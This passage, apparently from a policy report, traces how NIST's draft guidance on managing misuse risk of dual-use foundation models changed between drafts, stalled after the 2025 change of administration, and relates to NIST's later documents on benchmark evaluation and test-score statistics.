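Two smaller edits are consistent with the same complaint. The first draft opened by offering "guidelines", which the second changed to "voluntary guidelines". In the introduction, "best practices" became "procedures" and "a framework". Dropping "best practices" could matter in a lawsuit, where a lawyer may argue that a careful company follows best practice. Neither edit would stop a legislature from citing the document, since Ohio and Colorado both attached legal benefits to voluntary frameworks.

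SIIA got more of what it wanted in the three new appendices, which cover types of measurement task, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. They gave developers much of the technical detail that the first draft lacked. They also made the guidance stronger as well as clearer, because a company with worked examples can less easily claim that it did not know what to test.

### New titles, softer rules

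The institute reworded the titles of all seven objectives. The last column of the table describes the net effect of the changes under each title.

| | First draft | Second draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk | Clearer order of steps |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk | Weaker |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Clearer, slightly weaker |
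| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Mixed |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Weaker |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse | Stronger on reports from outsiders |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices | Weaker on accountability |

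Under Objective 1, the first draft had developers write threat profiles, assess their impact, and only then estimate the planned model's capabilities. The second draft puts the estimate first, which is more sensible because the profiles depend on it. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked for objectives that follow a model's life cycle. In its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favors stronger safety rules, had asked for a roadmap showing when to carry out each practice. The second draft includes a diagram that places the objectives in the life cycle.

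The new title of Objective 3 changes the objective's meaning less than it seems to. The first draft's glossary already defined model theft as a form of unauthorized access, and the text under the old title limited the objective to cases where protection was necessary. The second draft separates theft from the misuse of legitimate access and names specific security publications, which provides some of the detail IAPS wanted on theft. It also mentions physical security, as Schuett and colleagues had suggested.

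But the institute removed one practice from this objective, so the second draft has 20 practices instead of 21. Under that practice, a company would have compared the predicted risk from theft with its own tolerance before building a more dangerous model. The advice to "adjust or halt" development remains as a recommendation but no longer mentions the company's tolerance.

That deletion was part of a larger change, in which the second draft stopped asking each company to set risk thresholds. The Center for AI Policy had praised that recommendation, while SIIA had questioned whether the science was ready for it. Schuett and colleagues thought it was appropriate but wanted companies to use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. A company would then release a model only if the model lacked the dangerous capability or had adequate safeguards.

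Under Practice 2.1 of the second draft, developers should map expected capabilities to suitable mitigations. This resembles half of what Schuett and colleagues proposed, but it omits the test result, fixed in advance, that triggers a safeguard, and the rule that the company should otherwise hold the model back. The change therefore weakened the guidance, although their full proposal would have made it stricter.

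The second draft softened Objective 5 in a similar way. Practice 5.3 changed from "only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" to "adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments". Under the first draft, a company facing too much risk could modify, delay or cancel a release, but the second mentions only modifying or delaying it. The first draft's appendix on safeguards also said a company might have to "not develop the model at all", while the second refers to delaying development. SIIA had complained about Objective 5 in general but had not asked the institute to delete the options of cancelling a release or not developing a model.

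The second draft weakened some of the testing guidance and strengthened other parts. The first draft advised developers to rely on outside experts for red-teaming, and to claim that attackers were unlikely to misuse a model only after a well-resourced red team had tried and failed. The second draft lists independence as one factor in choosing a team and asks developers to evaluate whether the team can misuse the model, but the burden of proof is no longer explicit. The institute also added a strict rule that a substitute task must be at least as easy as the real harm, and told developers to check their measurements against what happened with similar models in the real world. This last addition responds to Schuett and colleagues, who had asked the institute to recommend that developers validate their tests, and it is one of the clearest improvements in the second draft.

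### Marginal risk enters the scope

In the first draft, the institute told developers to consider how much a model would help an attacker compared with other available tools, but it did not use the term "marginal risk". The Frontier Model Forum asked whether the institute meant marginal risk. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024) wanted the concept to govern decisions about release, and SIIA wanted it to protect developers of open models from overly strict treatment.

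The second draft's scope section says the whole document applies to the additional or novel risk a model introduces. This answers the Forum's question and makes the guidance clearer, but also narrower, since a developer can now set aside a danger that existing tools already pose. That is reasonable for biological weapons, where few people have the necessary help today.

Marginal risk works less well for the everyday harms the guidance also covers, such as sexual images made of real people without their consent. Many tools can already produce these images, so each new one might add very little risk, and its maker could conclude that the guidance requires almost nothing of it. The Forum itself had warned in a footnote that absolute risk may be the better measure for some societal harms. Its example was bias, where it matters more whether a system is biased at all than whether it is more biased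 than its rivals. The institute adopted marginal risk without adding that exception.

### Outside scrutiny and reports of misuse

The commenters disagreed about how much developers should reveal. Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment* (2024), written by scholars at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI and two other Stanford centers, urged stronger guidance on reproducible evaluations and third-party evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum agreed that transparency is crucial for reproducibility, but warned that published test prompts can end up in the next model's training data and that published methods can help attackers. It suggested releasing some of the prompts and keeping the rest hidden.

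The second draft gave each side some of what it asked for. It lists what a reproducible description of each evaluation should contain, such as the prompts, the settings and any AI model that graded the answers, which makes the Stanford request concrete. The institute also added warnings about sensitive information, including a suggestion that a company might share some records only with national security authorities.

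The institute gave up more on accountability. Under Practice 7.2 of the first draft, companies were to send information about their risk management to people independent of the project and free to disclose its deficiencies publicly. In the second draft, companies share the information with other developers and business partners "as appropriate", to advance the science of AI safety. A competitor that receives a report in confidence may learn from it, but has much less reason than an independent reviewer to embarrass the sender. The change wasn't needed to address commenters' worries about leaks, since the first draft already let companies withhold details that would endanger the public.

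The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, asked for a mechanism to report misuse after release in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The first draft already had a practice on sending reports to AI incident databases, so the request was partly redundant. The second draft expands Practice 6.3, which had covered reports from employees and contractors, to include concerns from the public. It also adds other model developers to the suggested recipients of verified reports.

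Schuett and colleagues wanted companies to report near misses too, events that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation has learned a great deal from such reports. The institute instead dropped "hazards" from the title of the reporting practice, which now covers only incidents of misuse. Someone who finds a dangerous weakness can still report it to the company under Practice 6.3, but the second draft does not advise the company to pass it on to an incident database.

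### The dispute over open weights

The first draft caused the most difficulty for developers who publish their models' weights, because they lose control of the copies. SIIA said that Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for an open one. The institute had anticipated part of the problem and suggested that open developers look for other ways to spot patterns of misuse and use what they learned in their next release. But the draft also said to release a model only when the risk was adequately managed, and it listed many safeguards that work only on a company's own servers, which made a closed release look like the normal way to comply.

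Defenders of open release argue that people can study an open model, check the developer's claims about it, and build on it without asking permission. Even Schuett and colleagues, who wanted more caution, listed new research, outside oversight and decentralized control among the advantages of open release. Princeton CITP argued that withholding a particular model might prevent very little, because attackers can get more out of an older model by adding software tools or running it more often.

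Suppose an existing open model succeeds at a step of an attack on 5 percent of attempts, and a new model succeeds on 20 percent. Five independent attempts with the old model have about a 23 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵). If attempts are cheap and the attacker can tell which one worked, the new model saves the attacker only a little money. Princeton CITP concluded that when the marginal risk is low, developers should consider alternatives to delaying a release, such as helping to protect the targets of attacks. A company could give software makers early access to find and fix flaws, or help social media platforms detect automated accounts. These defenses work against all attackers, whichever model they use.

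The argument applies only where the old model can sometimes succeed, because extra attempts don't help if its success rate is zero.

The best argument for caution is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible and the evidence about the model is poor. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot deny anyone access, including terrorists and authoritarian governments. They recommended that open developers consider alternatives, assess highly capable models more extensively for risk, and not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones.

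Being able to withdraw a model limits the harm from a testing mistake. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that testers have missed a danger that would cause harm *H* every year. A company that runs the model on its own servers might notice after a month and withdraw it, for an expected harm of 0.02 × *H*/12. If it publishes the weights and people use the copies for five years, the expected harm is 0.02 × 5*H*, or 60 times as much. But if another company would have published an equally capable model six months later, the first company's release adds only those six months of harm, and the ratio falls to 6.

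Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how soon others will match the model. For a model that only equals those people can already download, both arguments favor release, and the rule that Schuett and colleagues proposed would allow it. The arguments conflict over the most capable models, where every developer can say that a rival is about to catch up. If they all act on that belief, they will make it true.

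The sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Stanford HAI wanted open release to continue "absent evidence of marginal risk". Under that rule, poor tests favor release because they seldom produce evidence of anything. Schuett and colleagues would have developers withhold the weights of exceptionally capable models even if nobody had shown the models to be dangerous. Given how little existing measurements can rule out, their rule seems safer for the few most capable models, while the Stanford rule suits the many less capable ones. The drawback of withholding weights is that outside researchers see those models later and on the company's terms.

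The second draft is more favorable to open developers, and NIST's announcement described it as useful to them and proportionate in how it treats them. Most of the change consists of removing obstacles. The institute dropped the rule against releasing inadequately managed models, along with a passage in Objective 5 warning that sharing weights can limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The new reference to marginal risk also helps any open developer whose model is no better than its rivals'.

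The institute kept a warning in Appendix B that developers have very limited options once their weights are widely available. It added a suggestion to offer a model through an API first, a compromise both sides could accept. It also added protections outside the model, such as working with security professionals to fix flaws, that are very close to what Princeton CITP had proposed.

The second draft has no separate guidance for open models, which the Center for Data Innovation and Schuett and colleagues had both requested. SIIA had asked for advice adjusted to each degree of openness, from a hosted chatbot through API access to published weights and training data. The second draft has fewer rules that open developers could not follow, but they would still have to work out for themselves which practices apply.

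### Sharing the work, and requests that got nowhere

SIIA, Stanford HAI, and Schuett and colleagues all asked for more on the supply chain, which the first draft covered in a few sentences. The second draft addresses this in Section 3, on the roles of cloud companies, app stores and others. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the addition in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). The new section broadened the guidance but did not reduce the burden on developers as much as SIIA wanted, because all seven objectives still address the developer first.

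The institute did less to clarify which developers should follow the most extensive practices. Schuett and colleagues estimated that companies had released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 excluding narrow models, and that few if any posed serious risks. They feared that some developers would follow the entire document needlessly because the definition of a dual-use model was vague. They recommended that the institute expect the most extensive practices only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it rank the practices by urgency. In the second draft, the institute says only that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, and that developers may meet the objectives in a manner they consider proportionate to the risk. Size is a poor basis for deciding which practices a developer needs, because a small company can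 release a dangerous model.

Several commenters asked for practices that the institute did not add:

- Schuett and colleagues wanted makers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, a policy for keeping risks at an acceptable level, and to prepare a safety case before release. The second draft's objectives include neither, though they suggest aligning transparency reports with international commitments that call for safety frameworks.
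- The same authors wanted the guidance on monitoring to cover AI agents, whose misuse may not be visible in any single output. The Center for Data Innovation worried about misuse spreading through networks of agents, and Princeton CITP wanted scenarios for testing offensive ones. The new appendices discuss tests of models that act on their own, but Objective 6 still has no advice on monitoring agents.
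- The Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to separate predictable risks, with drug development as its example, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. The institute did not adopt the distinction. It would have been hard to apply, since the same general-purpose model may do both jobs.
- The Frontier Model Forum wanted an explicit distinction between a model and the system built around it. The second draft recommends testing at both levels but defines neither term.
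- The Center for AI Policy and MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) both called for future guidance on misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The Center for AI Policy suggested that NIST either write separate guidelines or expand these ones. The second draft still covers only misuse by people.

### Did the comments cause the changes?

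Several changes are easily explained by a presidential instruction rather than by the comments. In his National Security Memorandum of October 2024, issued after the consultation closed, President Biden told the institute to publish guidance on testing for biological, chemical and cyber dangers. The second draft cites that instruction, and two of its new appendices cover these subjects. According to a note in Appendix D, some of its cross-references may not match the main text, which suggests that staff wrote the appendix separately.

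The institute might have adopted the idea of marginal risk even if nobody had commented on the first draft. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which like NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, had endorsed it in a report on open models that both SIIA and the Frontier Model Forum cited.

The AI Alliance says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". That may well be true, but other commenters made similar requests about open models. In its announcement, NIST thanks commenters collectively and lists five main updates without attributing any of them to a particular submission. The evidence for influence is strongest where a request was specific and unusual, such as Princeton CITP's advice to help the people who defend against attacks. It is weakest for the softer wording on releases, which would have suited many companies and which the institute's staff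 might have chosen on their own.

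## The second consultation and the draft's status after January 2025

The AI Safety Institute published the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office and repealed Executive Order 14110, which had called for the guidance. Comments were due by 15 March, so all but the first five days of the consultation took place under the new administration.

On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence, directing officials to review what agencies had done under the repealed order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The misuse guidance was an obvious candidate, but NIST kept the consultation open and left the deadline unchanged when it updated its announcement of the draft on 4 February.

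### The surviving legal basis

In the introduction to the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute called its guidelines consistent with Executive Order 14110, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the National Security Memorandum of October 2024. (A footnote mistakenly places the act in title 14 of the US Code instead of title 15.) In the Federal Register notice, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), NIST claimed authority under the order and 15 U.S.C. 272, which sets out the agency's functions, and promised to post the comments on a web page named after the order.

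Of these, only the order and the memorandum told anyone to write this kind of guidance. After Trump revoked the order, the Commerce Department no longer had to produce guidelines on dual-use models. It could still do so, because its authority came from statute, which a president cannot repeal. NIST had written the AI Risk Management Framework under the 2020 act, and in January 2026 the House Science Committee was considering how to renew that act, according to its *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

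The memorandum was a separate document, so repealing the order did not automatically cancel it, and its instructions named the institute. The institute published no final text by the memorandum's deadline for guidance on testing, a little over five weeks after the comments closed. The Commerce Department did not mention the memorandum when it redefined the institute's work that June, and it is unclear whether the White House still treats those instructions as binding.

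### The March 2025 comments

Four nonprofit groups whose comments are public all wanted the institute to finish the guidance: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Institute for Security and Technology and the Center for AI Policy. Their comments are therefore a poor guide to what companies thought of it. Many of their requests concerned risks that the institute had left out.

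The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought the institute had concentrated too much on chatbots. It was also worried about biological AI models, which analyze, predict or generate biological sequences and structures. These models are the more likely source of a new and more dangerous virus, but they are hard for non-experts to use. A general-purpose model could help non-experts by explaining how to run them. The center therefore asked the institute to emphasize testing whether general-purpose models help people misuse biological ones, and to extend the guidance to the largest biological models.

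The center argued that these models already meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. That is doubtful for most of them, since the definition requires a model to be useful across a wide range of contexts. The practical case is stronger. Executive Order 14110's much lower reporting threshold for biological models suggests its drafters saw the same danger.

The center also wanted more attention to extinct pathogens, such as smallpox and old strains of influenza. People have little or no immunity to them, and recreating one would not require a specialized model to design anything new. The center was concerned about accidents too, which the institute had excluded from the guidance as a whole, though Appendix D let developers consider harm caused by careless researchers. The center expected well-meaning people to cause a significant share of the harm, for instance by following a model's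 instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. Account bans and searches for malicious intent would do little to prevent such accidents, because the users mean no harm.

CDT accepted the narrow scope and called the second draft a marked improvement. It worried that developers would take the exclusion of risks such as unlawful discrimination as a reason to neglect them, and pointed developers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Four months later, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework.

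The Institute for Security and Technology wanted AI agents added to the list of challenges in managing misuse risk. When agents act on the results of earlier automated decisions, the outcome is less closely tied to what the person who deployed them intended, so it is harder to say who is liable. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to replace its diagram of the AI life cycle, which has overlapping stages, with seven distinct stages running from data collection to ongoing monitoring. This would make it easier to assign a safeguard to a stage, but in practice developers return to earlier stages, which is why the AI Safety Institute had called risk management iterative.

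The Center for AI Policy concentrated on accountability and proposed five changes. It wanted companies to decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it, which the institute had recommended in the first draft and dropped from the second. It also wanted them to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, and to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse, so that a stolen copy of a model would be reportable before anyone had used it for an attack. The center asked which records developers should share beyond their public reports, and requested an appendix with examples of release strategies at different degrees of openness.

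None of the four based its argument on the change of government. The Institute for Security and Technology came closest. It conceded that its argument was perhaps out of place in a technical publication, then set out "for the record" why following voluntary guidance benefits companies. It said a careful company should face fewer lawsuits, attract investors and skilled staff, and be better placed to win government contracts. An administration hostile to regulation could accept all of this. Some of the evidence was weak. The institute cited a Bain report in which organizations with an effective approach to responsible AI earned twice the profit impact from their AI work, but well-managed companies may simply be good at both. Its point about contracts has since gained support, because the renamed center agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal buyers.

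The published summary of the Center for AI Policy's advice on the misuse guidance deals only with the document. The center raised political matters in other letters that spring, writing to the White House about Trump's new AI order and about what to put in his AI Action Plan. The consultation on the plan drew more than 10,000 comments.

### From the institute to CAISI

Outlining his plans at an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies want a place to find out whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The administration kept most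 of those responsibilities but changed the planned name, and in June Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Howard Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute's misuse guidance was voluntary and unfinished.

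The tasks listed in the same statement changed much less. CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. It would remain the industry's main contact in government for testing, the role that Biden's memorandum had given the institute. It would also develop guidelines and best practices, though Lutnick described their purpose as measuring and improving the security of AI systems and did not use the word "safety" in any of the tasks.

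Some of the subjects in Biden's memorandum disappeared, including harassment, impersonation, and models that act maliciously on their own. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which favors dangers a tester can already show over ones a developer has to forecast. Much of NIST AI 800-1 is about forecasting, since Objective 1 begins before the model exists. But a model that helps someone find software flaws is clearly a demonstrable risk, so the phrase did not rule out the document.

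Most of the new tasks concerned other countries. CAISI was to evaluate rivals' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in them, and assess the state of international competition. It was also to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The institute had represented the United States among other countries' safety institutes, and its international work now included resisting some of those countries' rules.

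Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes its president, Brad Carson, calling the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That describes the testing fairly but fits the advice to developers less well, because Lutnick kept guidelines in general without saying how a company should decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

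### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The House Science Committee summarized it for a hearing the following January. Among the plan's recommendations for CAISI, several of them shared with other agencies, were these:

- lead the evaluation of national security risks from frontier models, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons and new kinds of security flaws;
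- prioritize research on how AI systems work, how to keep them under human control, and how to make them withstand attack;
- gather intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects;
- write technical standards for high-security data centers;
- help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks;
- strengthen the government's ability to respond when AI systems fail.

Much of this overlaps with NIST AI 800-1. The evaluations cover the same dangers as its appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and secure data centers would help prevent the theft of model weights. The research on human control covers a subject that the institute had left out of the guidance and that the Center for AI Policy wanted NIST to take up. But the committee's summary doesn't mention forecasting misuse before training, choosing a release strategy or reporting on risk management. The White House assigned the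 government more testing but, at least in the parts the committee summarized, gave developers no new advice on what to do with the results.

Incident response is an example of a subject in the plan that moved forward. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a May 2026 presentation for NIST and CAISI, quoted the plan's text on the subject. By mid-November, about sixteen months after the plan, the center had issued key practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. NIST AI 800-1 did not move forward in the same way, although it already had a complete draft.

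### Dropping "safety", then "artificial"

In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies, universities and other organizations, which became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop reported that NIST attributed the change to a recommendation in the Action Plan. The consortium's six task groups would cover testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, measurement science, bias and the limits of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms. The name change alone is weak evidence of a change in the consortium's work, because its topics still included risks and impacts and biological security.

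In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law permits. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434. Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for systems that outdo people at essentially everything, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that current models fall well short of that. The order covers official communications, websites and documents that the law does not prescribe, but agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

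By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its web page, NIST kept Secretary Lutnick's list of the center's tasks almost word for word, but changed "AI" to "SI" and wrote "NIST staff" where he had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### The draft's status in November 2026

As of the dates below, NIST had published neither a final version of NIST AI 800-1 nor a withdrawal notice on any of the likely pages. The most informative of these is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's page for its guidance, *Guidelines* (2024), which NIST last updated on 17 January 2025, the last Friday of the Biden administration.

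| Page | Date | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's list of current drafts | 2 March 2026 | Both drafts of NIST AI 800-1 |
| The institute's guidelines page | 14 March 2026 | The second draft, under the institute's old name, with comments due by 15 March 2025 |
| NIST's announcement of the second draft | 27 March 2026 | A comment period "now open" until March 2025, and no withdrawal notice |
| The center's news list, kept by NIST | 4 June 2026 | The January 2025 draft as the latest item on misuse guidance |
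| NIST's list of AI news | 15 November 2026 | No final version among the items displayed |
| NIST's home page for CAISSI | 24 November 2026 | No mention of the draft |

The list of current drafts is weaker evidence than it looks because it still includes the July 2024 draft, which the second draft replaced, and a 2020 draft on explainable AI that NIST finished in 2021. Old web pages are also easy to leave unchanged. However, an outside tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, is consistent with the NIST pages. In December 2025, its latest entry on the document was the close of comments nine months earlier.

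There is one sign that people at NIST still regarded the draft as usable after the institute became CAISI. By September 2025 the agency was planning "overlays", selections of controls from Special Publication 800-53 adapted to AI systems. ExecutiveGov reported that they would draw on several documents, including "Draft NIST AI 800-1". NIST would be unlikely to base security guidance on a document it had rejected, but it evidently did not need a final version to use the draft.

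The second draft was still a draft in late November 2026, twenty months after the consultation closed. NIST had taken only five months to get from the second draft of the AI Risk Management Framework to the final text.

### Possible reasons for the silence

None of the NIST and Commerce Department documents described here gives a reason for the delay, so every explanation is an inference from other facts, some better documented than others.

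In the notice, NIST had cited a duty to produce guidelines under Executive Order 14110. The order's repeal removed that duty, so nobody had to finish the document. The repeal doesn't explain why nobody chose to finish it, since the statutes were still in force and NIST went on to publish other documents in the same numbered series.

The change in priorities is documented almost as well, in Lutnick's statement, the Action Plan and the center's dealings with companies. When NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the plan. A small staff with many new tasks would naturally put an old one aside. But the new tasks included writing guidelines, and the misuse draft dealt with the dangers Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on, so a director who wanted to publish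 it could have done so under his instructions.

The tone of Lutnick's statement and the removal of "safety" from two names are some evidence of political hostility. But the administration asked for cuts to a different NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, and the misuse guidance hardly touches the subjects it objected to there. The second draft was also friendlier to open models than the first, in line with the Action Plan's support for them. If politics stopped the document, the more likely reasons were its origin in Biden's order and the institute's name on the cover, and perhaps its advice to halt development when a company cannot protect a model from theft.

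Staffing changes are well documented for NIST as a whole but poorly documented for the people who wrote the draft. NIST lost hundreds of positions. In June 2025 it had acting heads for its finances, its legal office and its standards coordination office, among others, according to a presentation by NIST (2025). Chris Fall became CAISI's director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In October The Information reported that the White House planned to take on three of the center's senior officials because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center six months earlier, as summarized in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Turnover like this can delay a document for a long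 time. But the center also completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, so it had staff, and they were assigned to that work.

Another possibility, though no document supports it, is that the draft went out of date. The tests in its appendices were designed around the models of 2024, and the simpler biology tests were already of limited use when the draft appeared. Publishing it in 2026 would have meant redoing much of the technical detail, and by then no law or order required the agency to start that work.

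## The later NIST documents on benchmarks, statistics and monitoring

While NIST AI 800-1 remained a draft, the center published three more documents in the same numbered series. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated tests of language models. NIST AI 800-3, from February, is a paper on the statistics of test scores, and NIST AI 800-4, from March, surveys the problems of monitoring AI systems already in use. All three are mainly about measurement, with misuse as a side topic.

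### Running a benchmark test

In an automated benchmark test, software gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, often using another AI model as the grader. Two evaluators can easily get different scores for the same model. NIST said in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its announcement of the draft of NIST AI 800-2, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The center wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who run tests, but also for people who read the results, such as officials choosing which system to buy.

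The draft's three parts cover choosing an objective and benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Its main advice, as described in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), is that evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result before they start testing. They should then record what each benchmark actually measures, and whether it tests the ability in question directly or only a stand-in for it. For example, a hospital that wants a model to summarize patients' notes might find only benchmarks made of medical exam questions. A good score would be some evidence, but the hospital should record that it is indirect.

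To run the test, an evaluator has to decide how to word the prompts, how much computing effort to allow the model, and which tools it can use. The center wants these choices to keep scores comparable between models, resemble real use and control costs. Extra computing effort can raise a score, so scores from models with different allowances are not directly comparable. Internet access matters even more, because a model that can search the web may find the answers online.

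Evaluators should report a confidence interval or standard error with each score and limit their claims to what the test covered. For example, a score of 80 percent on a set of tax questions doesn't show that a model can do an accountant's job.

According to Smith, the center considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when the right answer is a matter of judgment, when the situation keeps changing, or when a person works alongside the model. Much of what the misuse draft covers is therefore poorly suited to them. A novice using a chatbot to grow a virus works with the model throughout, and an attack on a live network changes as the defenders respond. NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and expected to write guidelines for other kinds of test. The November 2026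 draft on uplift is one of those guidelines.

Comments on NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. NIST had promised to post every relevant comment on the misuse guidance, but it said it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, so outsiders will find it harder to trace which changes came from commenters. Some commenters published their own letters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. A coalition of civil rights groups praised the aim of making evaluations valid and reproducible in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raised the problem of readers without technical training, since test results increasingly feed into certification, regulatory compliance and insurance.

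The center does not appear to have finished the document. A 15 November 2026 copy of NIST's AI news list showed no final version, seven and a half months after the comments closed. In August NIST released a separate draft on evaluation, NIST AI 200-2, which describes a four-stage method that organizations can use to build tests around their own needs, and took comments until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

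### What a score stands for

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), deals with a problem that arises even if the evaluator has followed all of this advice. It distinguishes two quantities that a score of 70 percent can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on this set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the benchmark's makers might have included. The best estimate of both may be 70 percent, but their uncertainties differ.

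Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions, ten times each. The model always gets 60 of them right, gets 20 right half the time, and never gets the other 20 right. Its score is 70 percent. If the evaluator repeats the test with the same questions, the score can change only because of the 20 questions on which the model wavers. If *p* is the chance of a right answer on a question, *n* the number of questions and *K* the number of attempts at each, the standard error is

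√(sum of *p*(1 − *p*) / *K*) / *n* = √(20 × 0.25 / 10) / 100, or about 0.7 percentage points.

The margin at 95 percent confidence is therefore about 1.4 points either way.

For generalized accuracy, the evaluator also has to allow for the choice of questions, since another set of 100 might have contained more questions that the model always gets wrong. The usual formula for the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*. Here the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the standard error is 4.1 points and the margin about 8 points. The table gives the margins for the same mix of questions under three plans.

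| | 100 questions, one attempt each | 100 questions, ten attempts each | 400 questions, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 70% ± 4.4 | 70% ± 1.4 | 70% ± 2.2 |
| Generalized accuracy | 70% ± 9.0 | 70% ± 8.0 | 70% ± 4.5 |

Repeating the questions makes the evaluator much more certain of the model's score on this benchmark, but hardly any more certain of how it would do on similar questions. New questions help far more with that, even though the third plan uses fewer than half as many attempts as the second plan. If a rival model scored 74 percent with a similar pattern of answers, the evaluator could conclude after ten attempts at each question that the rival was better on this benchmark, but not yet that it was better at questions of this kind. Comparing the two models question by question might settle that.

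NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of the paper, reports that some pairs of real models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often use the standard deviation formula without saying which of the two accuracies they mean. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The 15-point margin on Claude's 2024 score of 13 out of 40 hacking challenges is for generalized accuracy, so it is the right one for judging Claude's hacking ability in general.

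Even that margin covers only chance in the selection of puzzles. A thousand more competition puzzles would narrow it but would not make the score a better measure of what a criminal could do.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a method that other fields have long used and AI evaluators seldom do, the *generalized linear mixed model*. The word "model" here means an equation for the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly. In the simplest textbook version, the equation is

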